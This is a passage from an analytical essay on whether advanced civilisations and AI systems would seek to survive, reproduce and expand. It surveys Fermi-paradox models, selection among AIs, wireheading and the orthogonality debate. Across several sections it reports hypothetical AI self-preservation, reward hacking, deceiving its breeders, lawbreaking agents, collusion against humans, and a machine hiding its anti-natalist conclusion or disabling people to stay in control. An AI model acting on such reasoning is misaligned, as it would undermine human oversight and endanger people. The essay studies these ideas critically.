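Ćirković also argues that better technology would reduce the need for new resources. Fusion in a star releases less than 1% of the star's mass as energy. A civilisation could get at least ten times as much from the gravitational field of the remnant the star leaves behind, and so could stay in its home system far longer than the star shines. Greater efficiency lets a satiable agent manage with less, but it gives an open-ended agent more reason to acquire resources. If better engineering lets a kilogram of rock support ten times as many plants, the next kilogram becomes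 ten times as useful.

Communication across a large civilisation is also slow. Signals take more than four years to reach the nearest star, so an agent whose calculations must all share their results may think better if it stays small. An agent that can divide its work into independent pieces avoids this problem. Ćirković also objects that settlers could destroy alien ecosystems, and that a state that builds fleets of conquest may turn them on its own citizens. These considerations would influence only some agents.

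Ćirković expects that a city-state would still watch the galaxy through small probes, much as Greek cities kept agents abroad. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes a related proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, in which large-scale expansion proves unsustainable and civilisations grow very slowly, if at all.

The futurist John Smart goes further in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), which proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space". Such a civilisation makes its computers ever smaller, denser and more efficient, and ends up in something like a black hole, which Smart suggests may be an ideal place for computing, learning and merging with other civilisations. He compares this to the development of an embryo, in which some stages occur reliably, and thinks civilisations that stayed in ordinary space would be rare failures. He recalls in *the goodness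 of the universe* (2021) that he presented the idea at a Royal Society conference in 2010.

Smart suggests testing this by checking whether radio leakage from a young civilisation stops as it matures, and whether planets with signs of life are scarcer in the older, inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone. But his comparison of civilisations with embryos assumes a great deal. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has shaped a program for building them, and we have no evidence of such a program for civilisations. An agent that prefers dense computers also wouldn't necessarily leave everything else alone, because it could live in a very small space and still send probes to collect fuel.

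### Waiting for the cold

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that a civilisation might expand first and then go to sleep. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer. Their reasoning is that erasing information can take less energy when it is colder. The physical minimum for erasing one bit at temperature *T* is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its final temperature, roughly 10³⁰ times lower, so the same energy could in principle erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

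An agent that wants to do as much computing as possible therefore seems to have a reason to secure its materials now and use them later. On these figures, the mass of the Earth alone, used once the universe has cooled, could power more computing than burning the whole observable universe today. So a civilisation with a limited goal might be content to stay at home and wait, though Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković warn that more expansive civilisations might be around.

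In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that waiting doesn't help. A computer needs somewhere to put the disorder it creates when it erases information, but that doesn't have to be the background radiation. The universe is full of things at different temperatures, and a civilisation can run its computers on those differences now without reducing what it can do later. It would gain from waiting only after it had taken control of all accessible matter and used it up.

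Bennett and colleagues also find that the cooling gives a civilisation an extra reason to expand. It could trap some of today's radiation in containers and exploit the difference in temperature as space outside grows colder. Even inert matter would be useful for this. The two sides disagree about when an agent that wanted to compute as much as possible would start computing, but both imply that it would first want to control a great deal of matter.

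### What a silent sky can show

If civilisations commonly expanded, we might expect astronomers to have noticed. They have found no galaxy that a civilisation has obviously rebuilt, and no sign that one has settled ours. This mismatch is often called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. Ćirković takes the lack of evidence as weak support for the city-state.

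Suppose our region of space contains no other civilisations, a thousand that never want to expand, or a thousand that each have an independent 1% chance of expanding visibly. In the first two cases, the sky would certainly be silent. In the third, the probability of silence would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Silence is therefore strong evidence against the third case, but we cannot use it alone to determine whether civilisations are absent or unwilling to expand.

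If motives explain why we see no alien civilisations, those motives must hold in nearly every civilisation. Even if 99% preferred to stay at home, a few exceptions could spread across the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could also have sent probes to ours by now, so the explanation has to cover them too.

The absence of alien civilisations is more plausible when we account for how little we know about the origin of life. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance that a civilisation arises at each star is the product of nine factors. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so we should expect about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anything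 from 0 to 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

They then recombined published estimates of the real factors and found about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These figures are rough, because the people who made the estimates may share the same mistakes. They still count against the assumption that someone else must already have taken what a machine from Earth might want because the universe is so large and old. Bostrom himself accepts that a latecomer might find nothing left to settle.

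Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control, could explain why humanity seems to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires *n* very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many small stars will far outlive the Sun, so most civilisations ought to appear long after ours. But if loud civilisations are going to fill the universe, other civilisations can arise in an empty region only before the loud ones reach it.

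By their estimates, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe, and we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We don't see them because they travel nearly as fast as their light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90% of light speed would reach us only 111 million years after we could first see it. By then it would already have taken over most of the places from which it could be seen. A great deal of expansion could therefore be happening elsewhere even though we see no sign of it.

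The model assumes that some civilisations expand and does not explain why. If expanding, or "loud", civilisations develop from quiet ones that typically last a million years, then we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand become loud. The rate could be that low because nearly all quiet civilisations choose not to expand, because they die out first, or because travel between stars is harder than Armstrong and Sandberg think.

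Machines might also spread unnoticed. A search for rebuilt galaxies would miss police probes, small solar collectors or a civilisation waiting for colder times. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of galaxy-sized engineering suggests loud civilisations are rare or absent, but does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. It favours looking for small artefacts closer to home, for example in images of the Moon's surface, as Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have suggested.

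## Inherited desires, edited desires and selection

A being can want to survive, reproduce and expand without having worked out that this would serve its other goals. Posthumans might inherit these desires from their human ancestors. And if some lineages grow while others don't, most beings in the far future could belong to the growing lineages, even if most beings today would rather not expand.

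### What an upload brings with her

Suppose a woman called Ines uploads her mind. If the copy is accurate, it misses her sister, fears heights and gets hungry at one o'clock, although it can't fall and has no stomach.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces feelings like these to how living things stay alive. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts from what it takes in, and dies if this stops. Natural selection favoured animals with internal tests that reject a dangerous action before it can kill them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it, and the sight of thorns makes it turn aside before they hurt it. Ines's upload would still have these tests, though it would no longer face most of the dangers they protect against.

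The fear of death is strong and nearly universal, so most uploads would probably want to keep living. The urge to reproduce is less dependable. Bostrom (2009) points out that people's current reproductive instincts don't maximise their fitness, and that evolution needs many generations to reshape them. Much of the desire for territory comes from a desire for status, which has no natural limit, because two neighbours who each want the larger estate can't both be satisfied.

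But Heylighen also observes that humans have many values, which often conflict and so keep each other from going to extremes. A hungry person eats without restraint until she is less hungry and remembers that she wants to lose weight. An upload that wanted to outdo a rival would still want friends and quiet evenings. Inheritance is therefore a good reason to expect posthumans to want very long lives, but a much weaker reason to expect them to want other galaxies.

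### Getting rid of a desire

People today can do little about the desires they inherit, but an uploaded person might be able to change hers as easily as the settings on a phone.

Omohundro predicted that machines would refuse such changes. In *The Basic AI Drives* he imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who alters it so that it enjoys burning them. By the agent's original standards, this is worse than being destroyed, because a destroyed agent burns no books. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes for Human Progress that humans also resist anyone who tries to override their goals for his own advantage, although a cult leader occasionally succeeds. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only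 with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it.

Yet many smokers would pay to lose their craving. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) described an addict who hates his addiction. The addict desires the drug, but he also wants not to act on that desire.

People who would delete one of their own desires don't refute Omohundro, because they have more than one goal. His book lover has a single final goal, so it has nothing to gain by changing that goal. A smoker wants cigarettes, but she also wants to breathe easily and see her grandchildren grow up. If these matter more to her, deleting the craving gets her more of what she already wants. Both the book lover and the smoker judge the change by the goals they have when they choose.

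Posthumans could therefore edit themselves in almost any direction. Ines might delete her dread of death and keep a mild preference for living. She might delete envy, and with it her wish for a larger estate. Someone else might delete his need for rest so that he could found more colonies. Posthumans could end up differing from each other far more than people do now.

A series of edits could also change someone in ways she never intended. An architect deletes her need for holidays because she wants to finish a cathedral. Ten years later she seldom sees her friends, finds loneliness a distraction, and deletes that too. She approved of each change, but before the first edit she would have refused the two together. She could have guarded against this by keeping a backup from that time and giving it a veto, like the one the Russian gave his wife. This assumes that she controls the editing, but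 an employer who ran copies of her might prefer them without the loneliness.

### Wireheading

Someone with these powers could also give herself satisfaction directly. This is usually called wireheading, after the wires in experiments on animals' brains. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small current into certain parts of their brains. In a later experiment, rats had an hour a day to press for food or for current, and some chose so much current that they starved.

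Software can do something similar. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, invented rules of thumb and scored them by how valuable they proved. One of its rules earned a high score by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its name to the list of their discoverers. Heylighen discusses the broader problem of reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that raises its score without achieving what its designers intended.

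Whether wireheading would end an agent's ambition depends on what the agent values. A robot that values winning chess games has no reason to set its win counter to a billion, since that would not win it any more games. A robot that values the number on the counter should change the number at once, but it may then want to keep the counter running.

Suppose a wirehead values each year of bliss equally, and there is a 1% chance each year that something will cut the power for good. It can expect about 100 years of bliss. If spending one day a year on guards and spare generators lowers the risk to 0.1%, it can expect to last about 1,000 years and have roughly 997 years of bliss after subtracting those days. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that such a machine would still have a use for extra resources, because they could prolong its reward or protect it from interruption.

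How many resources a superintelligence would want depends partly on whether its reward has a maximum. If it does, a small, well-defended power station could provide most of what the agent wants, but an agent that wants to make a stored number as large as possible will always have a use for more memory, because longer numbers take more space to store.

The starving rats secured no resources, and a posthuman who wired herself up might likewise lose all interest in paying for electricity. She could plan for this by first building a caretaker machine, which would then have a reason to secure resources for as long as it looked after her, even though she no longer cared.

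### One per cent a year

Wireheads who make no copies of themselves leave the future to those who do. This is selection, and it can work whether or not anyone wants it to. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ.
- Inheritance: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
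- Differences in growth: some variants spread faster than others.

Suppose nearly all posthumans keep their numbers constant, but the members of one lineage like to increase theirs. The lineage starts at one millionth the size of the static population and grows by 1% a year. After *n* years its size, as a fraction of the static population, is 10⁻⁶ × 1.01ⁿ. The two populations are equal when *n* is ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390 years.

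For most of that time the lineage would look unimportant. After a thousand years it is still only about 2% of the size of the static population. But 460 years after the two are equal in size, it is a hundred times as large. Starting at one billionth of the static population's size would delay this by only about 690 years.

This selection works only if the desire for growth is inherited reliably. Suppose that 1% of the lineage's members lose that desire each year and join the static population. The lineage's size is then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 each year, so it slowly shrinks. If half as many leave, the lineage still catches up with the static population, but it takes about 2,800 years. Beings who can edit their desires could therefore prevent this selection by changing their minds often enough, or speed it up by making their desire for growth permanent.

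No lineage can keep growing by 1% a year forever. A sphere that has expanded at the speed of light for *t* years grows in volume by about 3/*t* a year, which falls below 1% after 300 years. From then on, the lineage can maintain its rate only by using its space more intensively. The static population may still be there in year 1,390, as comfortable as before. Its share of the total will have shrunk, but it is harmed only if the growing lineage needs the static population's resources and can take them or outbid it for them.

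Selection also favors growth, whatever causes it. Hanson's uploaded lawyer multiplied because her copies could earn enough to support themselves. So the future could be full of beings that spread, even if many of them have no desire to.

### Bostrom's two bad endings

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom questioned the comforting belief that evolution leads towards things worth having. Evolution might not preserve the love and music it produced.

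In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads compete by replacing parts of their minds with standard modules that work better. Someone buys a module for arithmetic, then one for negotiation, and continues until nothing conscious remains. The economy flourishes, but nobody is left to enjoy it. In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but give up everything that isn't economically productive. Bostrom suggests that humour, dancing and art may have spread among humans partly because they signalled the fitness of people who were good at them. If posthumans could check each other's abilities directly, these signals would be useless. Those who only worked would then outcompete those who still spent time on jokes and dancing.

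Bostrom offered these as possibilities, and both require long, fierce competition in which the pleasant activities are a real handicap. If an hour of music makes an upload work better for the rest of the day, selection will favour uploads that listen to music. But his argument doesn't require anyone to choose either outcome. Each upload could regret the loss of music and still give it up because the others had.

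### Selfish machines

Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI. He expects many AI systems rather than one, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different tasks. New systems will resemble old ones because developers copy or imitate them, or at least reuse their designs and training data. Selection will operate on these systems because some will spread further than others, and he argues that it tends to favour selfish behaviour. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers will then mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out.

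One firm might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that helps, so it will generally do better and other firms will copy it. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones will outcompete it. This selection could be very fast, since a new generation of software might take minutes.

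By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret. By this broad standard, a combine harvester that replaces farm workers is selfish too. Hendrycks's argument may show that AI systems will displace people, but it doesn't show that they will want to survive or spread. To explain why many of them would preserve themselves, he repeats Omohundro's argument that they could not achieve their goals otherwise.

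### Lions and spaniels

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from mating. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance, whereas Boudry and Friederich think it determines what kind of creature results.

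In their view, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this test, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign whole systems at once, while natural selection works mostly through small changes passed from parent to offspring. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because an army may want lethal machines, just as some breeders want fighting dogs.

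Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion. People select AI for its usefulness, and an AI can be useful without caring whether it lasts. If the electricity failed, the AI would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. He also argues, less convincingly, that no agent could pursue a goal such as removing every obstacle, because the list of obstacles would never end. He compares this to chess, which has about 30⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. But chess programs beat the best humans without examining every sequence. A planner needs shortcuts, but it can still pursue a vast goal imperfectly.

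An AI that can work out which traits its breeders want might pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that deceives people to survive must already want to survive, so deception can't explain where that desire came from. They are right about its origin, but if training produced the desire by accident, deception could help it last. Boudry and Friederich say selection could build it up only if each generation became slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and responding, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

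### Breeders who compete

Even if people control which AI systems reproduce, competition can push them to choose systems they would rather not. Many pugs struggle to breathe because buyers like flat faces, even though breeders don't set out to cause the problem. Similarly, a developer that would prefer to release only cautious systems might release a bolder one to avoid losing customers.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always reward danger. Flying and nuclear power have become much safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. But poor understanding doesn't make selection blind, since breeders improved crops and animals long before anyone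 knew about DNA.

Their examples depend on customers and regulators who can see the danger and punish it. A plane crash kills the airline's own passengers, but if an AI agent breaks a law and nobody finds out, its owner may profit while a stranger bears the harm. Customers can also reward a trait that harms them because they don't notice the harm. Heylighen says that selection for usefulness tends to make AI submissive and flattering, and that flattery has encouraged some users in dangerous delusions.

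Competition between developers can therefore still reward systems that spread, even if, like Hanson's lawyer, they don't want to. Selection would favour a desire to spread if the systems began to copy themselves without human control, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on this. They compare such systems to domestic animals gone feral. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says Darwinian selection has been proven to produce selfish creatures, both in computers and in nature, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions. In the Human Progress essay, he says self-replicating AIs should probably be banned, because anything that survived millions of rounds of selection would behave like a hardy weed.

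Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would shape superintelligent machines, even ones outside human control, because such machines could plan their own development. A single machine with no rivals could do so, but a thousand rival machines might be in the same position as the developers, each able to plan its own changes but under pressure to keep up with the rest.

### Stopping selection

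Stopping selection requires removing at least one of Lewontin's conditions. A singleton could limit how much posthumans may edit their desires, which would reduce variation. It could require every copy to accept a limit on further copying, so that nobody inherits unlimited growth. Or it could remove the advantage of growing. In the example, taking slightly less than 1% of the growing lineage each year would hold its size steady. Bostrom argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, a globally coordinated policy of this kind would be the only way to avoid the bad endings he described.

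Independent powers could try to do the same by agreement. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could thwart selection among AIs, but the incentives to break an agreement are strong. He imagines wartime leaders who are certain they will lose unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and who see a 10% chance of losing control if they do. They may take the risk, although both sides would be better off if neither did. Bostrom (2006) suggests in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to.

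An agreement also has to cover nearly everyone, since the growing lineage in the example began at only one millionth the size of the rest. The agreement is much easier to enforce early, while that lineage is tiny. By the time the lineage is as large as the rest of the population combined, it may be able to refuse.

Hendrycks suggests that AIs, with human help, could form a "Leviathan", a group that bands together against any member that seeks too much power. This works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined, and the group might collude against the people it was meant to protect.

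A singleton could also be dangerous. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and one with an open-ended goal might fill the galaxy even without competition. Its departments might also grow at one another's expense. Hendrycks notes that in 2010 one part of the American government was urging people to eat more cheese while another was urging them to eat less saturated fat. A singleton would have to control these parts even after some had moved to other stars.

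## Would moral insight supply the motives?

A singleton with no rivals could do whatever it thought best, and some people expect it would judge this very well. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. If that were true, we could predict what a superintelligence would want by working out what is good, without knowing how engineers had built it.

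This prediction needs two premises:

1. There is something for greater intelligence to find. It could be a set of moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them or, if there are none, a best way to make our own conflicting values consistent.
2. Finding it would move the agent to act on it.

Together the two premises imply moral convergence, in which superintelligences that start with different goals end up with the same ones. Neither premise is about survival, reproduction or expansion, so someone who accepts both still has to say which morality a superintelligence would find.

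### Knowing what is good and wanting it

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that a superintelligence might reason about morality better than any human, but denies that it would have to care. Suppose the seed-bank machine has read all of moral philosophy, and a manager asks whether it would be wrong to take a village's water for the seeds. The machine correctly answers that it would, then takes the water because its only final goal is to keep the seeds alive. It also has no reason to adopt a better goal, since a machine that cared about villages would save fewer seeds.

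People sometimes revise their deepest aims after thinking about them, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. Hunger strikers override the drive to eat, but they still get hungry. He also points to reinforcement learning, in which engineers can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points by moving in endless circles instead of playing the game as intended. He admits that it is an open question whether just any reward could be used to train a system to do a wide range of real-world tasks.

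The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung replies that this concerns moral ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. But if a mind learns to predict other people partly by coming to care about them, it would usually acquire the goal along with the ability. Dung's distinction therefore doesn't refute Railton's suggestion, which remains a reason to investigate how minds learn.

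Olle Häggström has set out a more direct argument. It assumes moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and that a superintelligence could know these truths. It also assumes moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it. If these assumptions hold, a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But many internalists hold only that such judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

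In Dung's view, even the strongest internalism offers no comfort, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it. An internalist can agree that such a professor might exist, but will say that he doesn't really judge that he ought to follow the advice, and only uses the word "ought" as other people do. In the same way, an internalist will say that a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips has not made a sincere moral judgement.

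### An intelligence that questions its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) make the strongest opposing case in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. One is skill at reaching a given goal, which can go with any goal. The other is general intelligence, which they think a machine would need to escape human control, and which includes the ability to question whether a task is the right one. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

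Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program whose thinking extends far beyond the board. It works out that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why the program could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts them. They find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and exclude the second.

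Dung would allow that the program can have both thoughts. It can think that some things matter more than Go, but because it wants only to win, this thought doesn't affect what it does. The thought of being switched off does, since that would stop it from winning. Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of reply and say that anyone who separates moral insight from moral motivation needs to defend the separation. The defence works well for an agent with one clear goal, but less well for an agent with many vague, conflicting goals, as people have. Such an agent has to decide which goals matter more before it can act, and that reflection could change what it wants.

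Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues against the claim that every superintelligence would end up with the same morality. If the claim were true, people who wanted to build an immoral superintelligence would fail even if they knew about this convergence and did all they could to prevent it. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect it to a simpler system that asks which action would produce the most paperclips and then takes that action. The combined system would plan superbly for making paperclips. Even if the oracle could also answer moral questions, the simpler system would never ask it any.

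Armstrong's examples strongly suggest that a superintelligence could have bad goals. They don't show how common such goals would be, since most designers would not deliberately combine superintelligence with bad goals. Some designers might even build a machine that wants to do what is right.

### What different moralities would have it want

If classical utilitarianism is correct, a superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would try to produce the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports estimates that computers in the Milky Way could run 10⁴⁵ digital people per century, and that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ in all. A superintelligence that expected these people to be happy would have a very strong reason to expand. It would create minds, though not necessarily ones like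 its own, and would preserve itself only while doing so helped increase the total.

It might treat existing people the same way. D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* reports that Bostrom considered a world where the morally best course would be to turn all human matter into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom preferred to set aside a small corner of the universe for people, even if that meant slightly less value overall.

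An agent that gives priority to preventing suffering may want to create no new minds, or only minds that cannot suffer. It could still have a reason to travel, such as to help animals suffering on a distant planet or to stop someone else from filling a galaxy with miserable minds.

An agent bound by rights faces a different problem, because creating someone may violate that person's rights. D'Alessandro describes an argument that it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without her consent, that every life involves serious harm, and that nobody can consent to being born. Someone who is never born has no rights to violate, so the safe course is to create nobody.

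A related argument requires only that harms count for more than benefits. Suppose a life will contain 80 units of good and 20 of bad. If one unit of harm counts as much as two units of benefit, starting this life scores 80 − 40 = 40. If it counts as much as five, the score is 80 − 100 = −20, and starting the life is wrong, even though the person living it may be delighted with it. The score is negative at any weight above four. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* observes that most people who believe in such duties would reject this result. They could choose a lower weight, or deny that starting a good life harms anyone.

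The same rights would seem to forbid sterilising people, so the agent might refuse to help create anyone, or switch itself off. But D'Alessandro warns that it may expect people to use it, or a modified version of it, to create 10²³ or more new beings, and may regard this as its own future wrongdoing. Disabling the 10¹⁰ or so people alive today could then seem the lesser wrong. This would give the agent a reason to stay in control, even though its principles favoured doing as little as possible. The argument holds only if the agent identifies with its later versions and believes that it may commit a smaller wrong now to avoid a larger one later.

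| What the agent puts first | Its own survival | New minds | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greatest total happiness | While it is useful | As many happy ones as possible | As much as adds happiness |
| The least suffering | While it can prevent suffering | None, or only ones that cannot suffer | To prevent suffering elsewhere |
| Rights against imposed harm | Not required, unless it must prevent its own misuse | None, on the strictest view | Only if it imposes on nobody |

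### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, worked out one of these possibilities in detail. Anti-natalism is the view that bringing new sentient beings into existence is wrong or bad. Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that is kind, respects human interests and knows more about ethics than anyone. People accept it as an authority. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

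1. People value happiness for all sentient beings, and the machine respects this.
2. It discovers that living things suffer far more often than they notice, and almost never achieve even a neutral balance over their lives.
3. It finds that suffering is more than the reverse of joy. Suffering demands change urgently and brings a sense of losing control. The machine concludes that people's own values, properly understood, put reducing suffering above increasing happiness.
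4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. So it is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist.

People cannot accept the conclusion because of what Metzinger calls existence bias. Evolution has made survival the default human goal, so people will do almost anything to prolong their lives, even when this is irrational or against their own interests.

Metzinger says the scenario is not a prediction, and he gives it no probability. He wants to show that a machine could arrive at anti-natalism through evidence and compassion, without any fault in its design. His machine only tries to make human values consistent, so the scenario relies on the second version of the first premise and does not assume that there are moral truths.

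### Is there more suffering than joy?

Metzinger concedes that the claim about how much creatures suffer may be false. Happiness can also outweigh frequent suffering if it is intense enough. Suppose a woman is slightly uncomfortable for nine of her 16 waking hours, scored at −1 an hour, and happy for the other seven, scored at +3 an hour. She suffers for most of the day, but her total is +12. An hour of agony could also outweigh a pleasant week. The machine would need a scale for comparing intensities, and Metzinger leaves open what measure of suffering it would develop.

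It would also have to explain why so many people are glad to be alive. Existence bias offers an explanation, because natural selection would favour creatures that cling to life even when they are miserable. This is a good reason to be cautious when people say they are glad to be alive. But selection also gave animals their dislike of pain. A burn feels urgent because an animal that ignored it might die, while an animal loses nothing by ignoring a sunset. If we should distrust the wish to live because it evolved, we should also distrust the urgency of suffering, which the third step depends on.

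That step is also weak because Metzinger leaves open whether the machine would give suffering absolute or merely relative priority. Most people would help someone with a broken leg before cheering up someone who is already happy. They may do so because the injured person is worse off, without thinking that no amount of happiness could make up for a broken leg. Absolute priority could make it wrong to start an otherwise wonderful life because of a single headache, whereas under relative priority the answer depends on how much extra weight suffering gets, as it did for the life with 80 units of good.

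The fourth step is true, but nobody can benefit from not existing either. A being who never exists has no best interest for the machine to serve. The machine could instead argue that the world is better without that being, but then it would have to show that the joy that being would have had doesn't matter.

### From fewer births to none

Even a sound argument against having children would not justify killing anyone. Metzinger notes that anti-natalists generally oppose killing, and Torres reports that the philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children. If everyone made that choice, humanity would disappear in about 120 years.

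The machine could not simply impose extinction, because it also wants to minimise frustrated preferences. Billions of living people want children or grandchildren, or want their language and work to outlast them. The machine could try persuasion, but D'Alessandro doubts that extinction would be voluntary in the sense that matters if a superhumanly persuasive agent had campaigned for it. Metzinger expects people would declare war on the machine at once. A war would cause immense suffering, so a machine that foresaw one might do better to keep its conclusion secret.

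Ending humanity would also leave wild animals still suffering. Metzinger says that even if every human became a "vegan Buddha", vast numbers of suffering creatures would still surround them.

### Whose values would the machine be serving?

Lukas Gloor published *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce future suffering. He sees much merit in the idea of existence bias, but he mainly objects that there is probably no single correct way to teach a machine to "solve ethics".

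A machine that infers people's values from their choices can never conclude that they are biased, because whatever they choose counts as what they value. It could instead estimate what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but then someone has to decide which inconsistencies to remove, and how. For example, a man might say that nothing matters more than suffering, yet be willing to endure years of illness to stay alive. One method would treat his wish to live as a mistake, while another would treat his statement about suffering as an exaggeration. By choosing the method, the designers may decide in advance whether the machine will favour anti-natalism.

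Gloor also objects that Metzinger considers only how experiences feel and leaves out people's life goals. A mountaineer may be cold and frightened for most of an expedition and still be very glad she went. If most people still rejected the machine's conclusion after hearing its best arguments, it is unclear why anyone should call that conclusion theirs. Gloor accepts that some unwelcome discoveries could be right, since people have had moral blind spots before. But his objection seriously weakens the first premise in the form Metzinger uses. Without moral truths, there may be many ways to make human values consistent and no best one.

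Metzinger also describes an alternative, Scenario 2, in which meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology make people's lives truly worth living, or the superintelligence redesigns their brains to achieve this. Gloor prefers this future. He wants a plan with very broad support, comparatively little suffering and safeguards against disaster, and universal anti-natalism would almost certainly lack that support. He would let people who enjoy rock climbing keep their occasional fear of falling, because objecting to it would be uncooperative.

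Metzinger suspects that people would fight Scenario 2 as well. They would have less reason to fight it if they could accept or refuse each change for themselves. If the changes worked, the machine would have much less reason to prevent births. Unless it gave suffering absolute priority, it might even encourage births, reversing its view of reproduction without any change in its values.

### Would it mind ending itself?

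Metzinger claims that a fully rational superintelligence would never object to ending itself. If it had good reasons to destroy itself, or just no reason to continue, it would have no bias holding it back. This appears to contradict Omohundro's prediction that almost any advanced system would protect itself.

The two claims are mostly compatible. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it has games to win, and would lose that reason if it had no more to play. Metzinger's machine also has a positive reason to continue, as long as it can prevent suffering.

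But Metzinger's "never" is too strong, because he treats a wish to exist as a bias. A machine might value its existence as a final goal. It would then have a serious problem with ending itself, and this would not be a mistake in reasoning about how to get what it wants.

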